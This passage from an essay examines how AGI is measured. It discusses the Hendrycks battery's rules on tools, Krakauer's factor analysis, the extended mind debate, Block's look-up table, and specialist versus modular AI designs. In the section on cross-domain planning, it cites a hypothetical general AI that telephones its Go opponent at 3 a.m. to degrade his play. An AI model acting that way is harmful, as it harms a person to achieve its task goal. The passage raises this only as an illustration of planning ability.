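Hendrycks and colleagues turn their standard, a well-educated adult, into a long list of tests. The tests cover ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now old, so their scores are more useful as examples of how the tests work than as a guide to current AI.

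Arithmetic is worth two percentage points, one for calculations with numbers of up to five digits, such as 2,405 × 61, and one for simple word problems. Testers have to turn tools off. The battery doesn't include 20-digit multiplication, so the example model loses no points for failing at it, and attaching the CPU doesn't change its score.

Even the five-digit requirement is loose, because a score above 95% on the GSM8K word problems is enough for both points, as long as the model hasn't memorised the problems. GPT-4 received both points, although Dziri and colleagues had found that it multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

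The rules on tools also vary. Testers turn tools off for common sense, long-term memory and made-up facts, but allow search for questions about current affairs, such as whether a country is at war, presumably because a model's weights can't contain yesterday's news. The human standard also depends partly on tools, since the battery includes drawing complicated images, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge people often can't do without one.

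### When a module is a contortion

The main capability contortions that Hendrycks and colleagues describe are the use of long inputs and search to work around poor memory. Long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't work for tasks that build up weeks of material. Search hides the model's lack of any lasting memory of its own experience.

Yet they suggest that genuine long-term memory could itself be a module, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a finished model, which would keep changing as the model had new experiences. So a component can be separate without being a contortion. They object to long inputs and search mostly because of what these methods can't do.

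This suggests treating a workaround as a contortion if it fails where the ability it replaces would succeed. For example, in one task from the battery, the system is told a story of about 3,000 words and asked about the plot in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. A system that relies on a long input would fail because the new session starts without the story, while one with a good memory module would pass.

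By this test, the CPU isn't a contortion. It multiplies more accurately and with less computation than the core model, and it handles longer numbers easily. But the battery still excludes an outside calculator from the arithmetic questions. A calculator between two of the model's layers, like that of Dietz and Klakow, is not an external tool in the usual sense, so testers might leave it on, and the same multiplier could then count when it is inside the model but not when it is outside.

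The rules about tools explain at most part of why GPT-5 scored below 100%. It scored zero for storing long-term memories, which is worth ten points, and for avoiding made-up facts, which is worth four. If testers had accepted modules that did both perfectly, its score would have risen from 57% to 71%. Most of the other missing points were for vision, hearing, working memory and speed.

### Is chain of thought a contortion too?

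A critic could point out that a reasoning model uses its strength in writing to make up for how little it can compute in one pass. GPT-5 took the tests in "Auto" mode, which lets it write a chain of thought when a question seems to need one. If the tests allow this workaround, excluding a calculator seems arbitrary.

Being a separate component is a weak reason to exclude a calculator while allowing chain of thought, which the core model writes itself. A memory module would also be separate, and Hendrycks and colleagues are willing to accept one. A better test is whether a substitute fails at tasks that the ability itself handles. Chain of thought falls short when there is no time to write, and the battery penalises this separately by testing speed. GPT-5 scored three out of ten for speed, partly because it often took a long time to answer when reasoning. The critic therefore has a good case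 against excluding calculators, but not against the complaint about long inputs, because they fail at tasks that memory handles.

The critic could also object to turning off parts of a system at all. If an AI consists of four programs that are useless separately but reason well together, testing one of them alone is a poor way to judge the whole. The human brain also relies on its parts working together. Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus in 1953, but nobody discounts other people's memories because they depend on a part that a surgeon could remove.

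The battery excludes only external tools, such as internet search, so testers don't have to remove a system's built-in modules. But it doesn't specify whether programs that communicate through tool calls are external to each other. A system could be broad and reliable in everyday use and still score below 100% because testers had turned off a module it normally runs with. A perfect score is therefore stronger evidence for generality than a lower score is against it.

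### Krakauer's factor analysis

Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view, that intelligence belongs to the individual together with its tools. He expects tests that exclude tools to lose their meaning as tools become standard. He also argues, based on an analysis of 39 language models and 14 tests, that AI has been moving away from a single general ability.

The analysis uses a method that psychologists apply to human test scores. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. Its share of the variation is large when people or models that do well on one test also do well on the others. In human tests, it is typically 40% to 60%. If every pair of k tests had the same correlation r, the share would be

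(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With four tests, a correlation of 0.9 gives 92.5%, and no correlation at all gives 25%.

The table shows Krakauer's results for tests of general knowledge, school word problems, competition mathematics and short programs.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
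| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The share fell from 92% to 64%, but the last figure comes from only four models. With so few models and only four tests, Krakauer can't check whether the result is due to chance, and he calls it descriptive. A comparison with a fifth test, of difficult science questions, is somewhat stronger. In that comparison, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, which had seven models each.

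Krakauer attributes the decline to growing differences between models, including the use of tools. But he didn't compare the same models with and without tools, and the tests were designed for models without them, so the results can't show that tools caused the decline. Part of the decline may be because the tests became too easy. When most models score close to 100%, the remaining differences are small and due more to chance, which lowers the correlations.

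The method also doesn't measure generality in the usual sense. If 1,000 models could do almost everything on four tests and differed only by chance, the first component's share would be only slightly above 25%, even though each model had a wide range of abilities. Krakauer acknowledges that general intelligence in this statistical sense refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. The case for counting a system's tools therefore has to rest on other arguments.

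### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known argument for counting tools as part of the mind in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Their parity principle holds that we should count a process outside the head as thinking if we would count it as thinking inside the head.

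Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person uses as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook counts because he always has it, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. He also accepted each entry as true when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary. The CPU meets the first three conditions if it is always connected and the model uses its results without checking them. It doesn't meet the fourth, because the model hasn't seen the product before the CPU returns it.

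By the parity principle, if the copy of the example model with the multiplier between its layers can multiply, then so can the copy that calls the same multiplier as a tool.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008) that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. Elsewhere, they joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is connected to a mathematician. They also argue that thinking involves states whose meaning doesn't depend on convention. The words in Otto's notebook, like the binary digits in a CPU, have meaning only because people agree on how to read them.

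Adams and Aizawa are right that a connection isn't enough to make the CPU part of the cognitive system, since the CPU is also connected to the power supply. But their requirement that cognition involve states with meaning of their own doesn't clearly separate the CPU from the core model. The model's tokens also get their meaning from human language, and philosophers disagree about whether its hidden states have any meaning of their own.

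A system can also be general without being a single mind. A hospital can treat a wider range of illnesses than any of its doctors can, whether or not the hospital itself thinks. Even if Adams and Aizawa are right about minds, the example model and its CPU may form a more capable system than the model alone.

### Block's look-up table

A well-known problem with judging a system only by its behaviour is that an unintelligent system could behave intelligently. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour and store them all in a machine. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block compares its intelligence to that of a toaster,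 because the programmers did all the thinking.

The machine shows that a system could in principle behave intelligently without being intelligent, which is a problem for any definition of intelligence that ignores how behaviour is produced. But nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. If the judge could choose between 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, it would need at least 10⁹⁰ of them, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a table with the product of every pair of 20-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10³⁹ entries. A CPU doesn't need such a table because it can multiply any pair with the same short program.

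Block's machine is still relevant to systems with many modules. The machine's replies reflect the work of its programmers. Similarly, if engineers add a module for every task they foresee, the system's successes partly reflect the engineers' foresight. Since a real system can't store an answer to everything, testing it on tasks that nobody foresaw can show whether it depends on that foresight.

### Specialisation instead of generality

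Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues propose replacing AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this ability could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure this ability by how quickly the system learns new skills. They don't define which tasks are useful, and say their argument doesn't depend on the exact definition.

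They argue that limited resources favour specialists. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same weights. AlphaFold achieved its results with a design and training specific to predicting the shapes of proteins. They therefore doubt that an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry would match a specialist at either. For important work such as medicine, they would build the best available specialists and, where necessary, have people design how those specialists work together.

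Attached modules weaken this argument against general systems. If a core model can call AlphaFold, the combined system gets AlphaFold's predictions without the core model having to learn protein folding itself. Goldfeder and colleagues partly allow for this, since they accept that a broad system might match a specialist if it contains specialised parts.

Their preference for coordination designed by people is also hard to reconcile with their own measure. Suppose a hospital needs to combine two specialist programs for a new task. If engineers would take three weeks to connect the programs, and a core model could read the manuals and connect them in an hour, the system with the core model would adapt about 500 times faster.

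### One core model or a collection of specialists

Eric Drexler (2019) describes a much larger collection of specialists in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects that many AI services, each with a limited job, could together do everything people want from AGI. Some services would develop new ones. No single agent would have to run the whole collection or pursue goals of its own. People could test each service separately and replace one without rebuilding the rest.

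Kristinn Thórisson and Eric Nivel raise a difficulty for this kind of design in *Holistic Intelligence* (2009). They argue that some features of general intelligence, such as attention and learning, affect most of what a mind does, so engineers have to design the whole system around them from the start and can't connect them later as separate components.

Suppose the town from the earlier example closes a bridge for six months, and the detour adds an hour to three hospital nurses' journey to work. The town has a program that plans bridge repairs, and the hospital has one that makes rotas and another that writes letters. Each may do its own job perfectly, but none of them connects the bridge closure with the rota. The repair program has no information about nurses, and the rota program treats the three nurses as available at the usual times.

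A general system that used the same modules for its calculations could make the connection itself. It would find out when the bridge will close, work out which nurses the closure affects, and turn the longer journeys into new constraints for the solver. It might also ask the nurses whether they would rather start later or work fewer night shifts for six months.

Yudkowsky considers the ability to plan across domains an important part of general intelligence. The Go program AlphaGo could plan only moves on the board. A general AI trying to win at Go might realise that its opponent would play worse after a bad night's sleep, and telephone him at 3 a.m. Adding a telephone module to AlphaGo wouldn't enable it to form this plan, because nothing in its training connects telephones with Go.

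Modern language models partly overcome Thórisson and Nivel's objection. The core model can follow the whole problem and pass each module only what it needs, so the solver doesn't need its own attention or learning. Lasting learning is harder. If the model learns that one nurse can't drive, this won't affect next month's rota unless the system saves the fact and retrieves it at the right time.

A central model can also reduce the number of connections that engineers have to build. Connecting every pair of n specialists directly takes n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 45 for ten specialists and 4,950 for 100. Connecting each specialist only to a central model takes n connections, or 100 for 100 specialists. Engineers can get the same reduction without a central model if all the programs share a data format. But a shared format only lets the programs exchange information, and someone or something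 still has to notice that the bridge closure matters for the rota.

### Who handles a new task

For each new task, either people or the core model must choose the modules and formulate the problem for each one. If people do this every time, the system depends on human generality, however many modules it has. If the core model does it, the breadth comes from the combined system, even when the modules do most of the calculation.

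A router can choose a module without formulating the problem. It could recognise the word "nurse" and send the manager's message to the rota program, which would produce a rota that doesn't allow for the detour. Formulating the problem requires understanding why the closure matters and which constraints it changes.

The number of modules is a poor guide to how general a system is. A model with a single code interpreter may formulate thousands of different problems and write a program for each, while a product with 500 specialist tools may be able to use them only in sequences that engineers wrote in advance.

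Most real cases fall between these. The ward manager may do part of the work by noticing that the bridge will close and asking the system to adjust the rota, leaving it to find the dates and write the constraints. One could measure how much the system can do alone by giving it 100 unfamiliar requests and counting how many it completes without anyone changing its software, adding instructions or correcting its formulation. The count would depend on how much detail the requests included. "Plan next month's rota" is a harder test than "allow an extra hour for the three nurses who cross the bridge", because the system has to discover the closure itself.

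Drexler's collection could in principle do all this without a central model. One service might detect that the closure affects the hospital, another might formulate the new constraints, and a third might build a missing tool. If they did this reliably for unfamiliar tasks, the collection would get the same score on Legg and Hutter's measure, and the same grade from Morris and colleagues, as a central model that behaved the same way. Metaculus's rule might still exclude the collection, depending on whether its services could explain their work as a single system.
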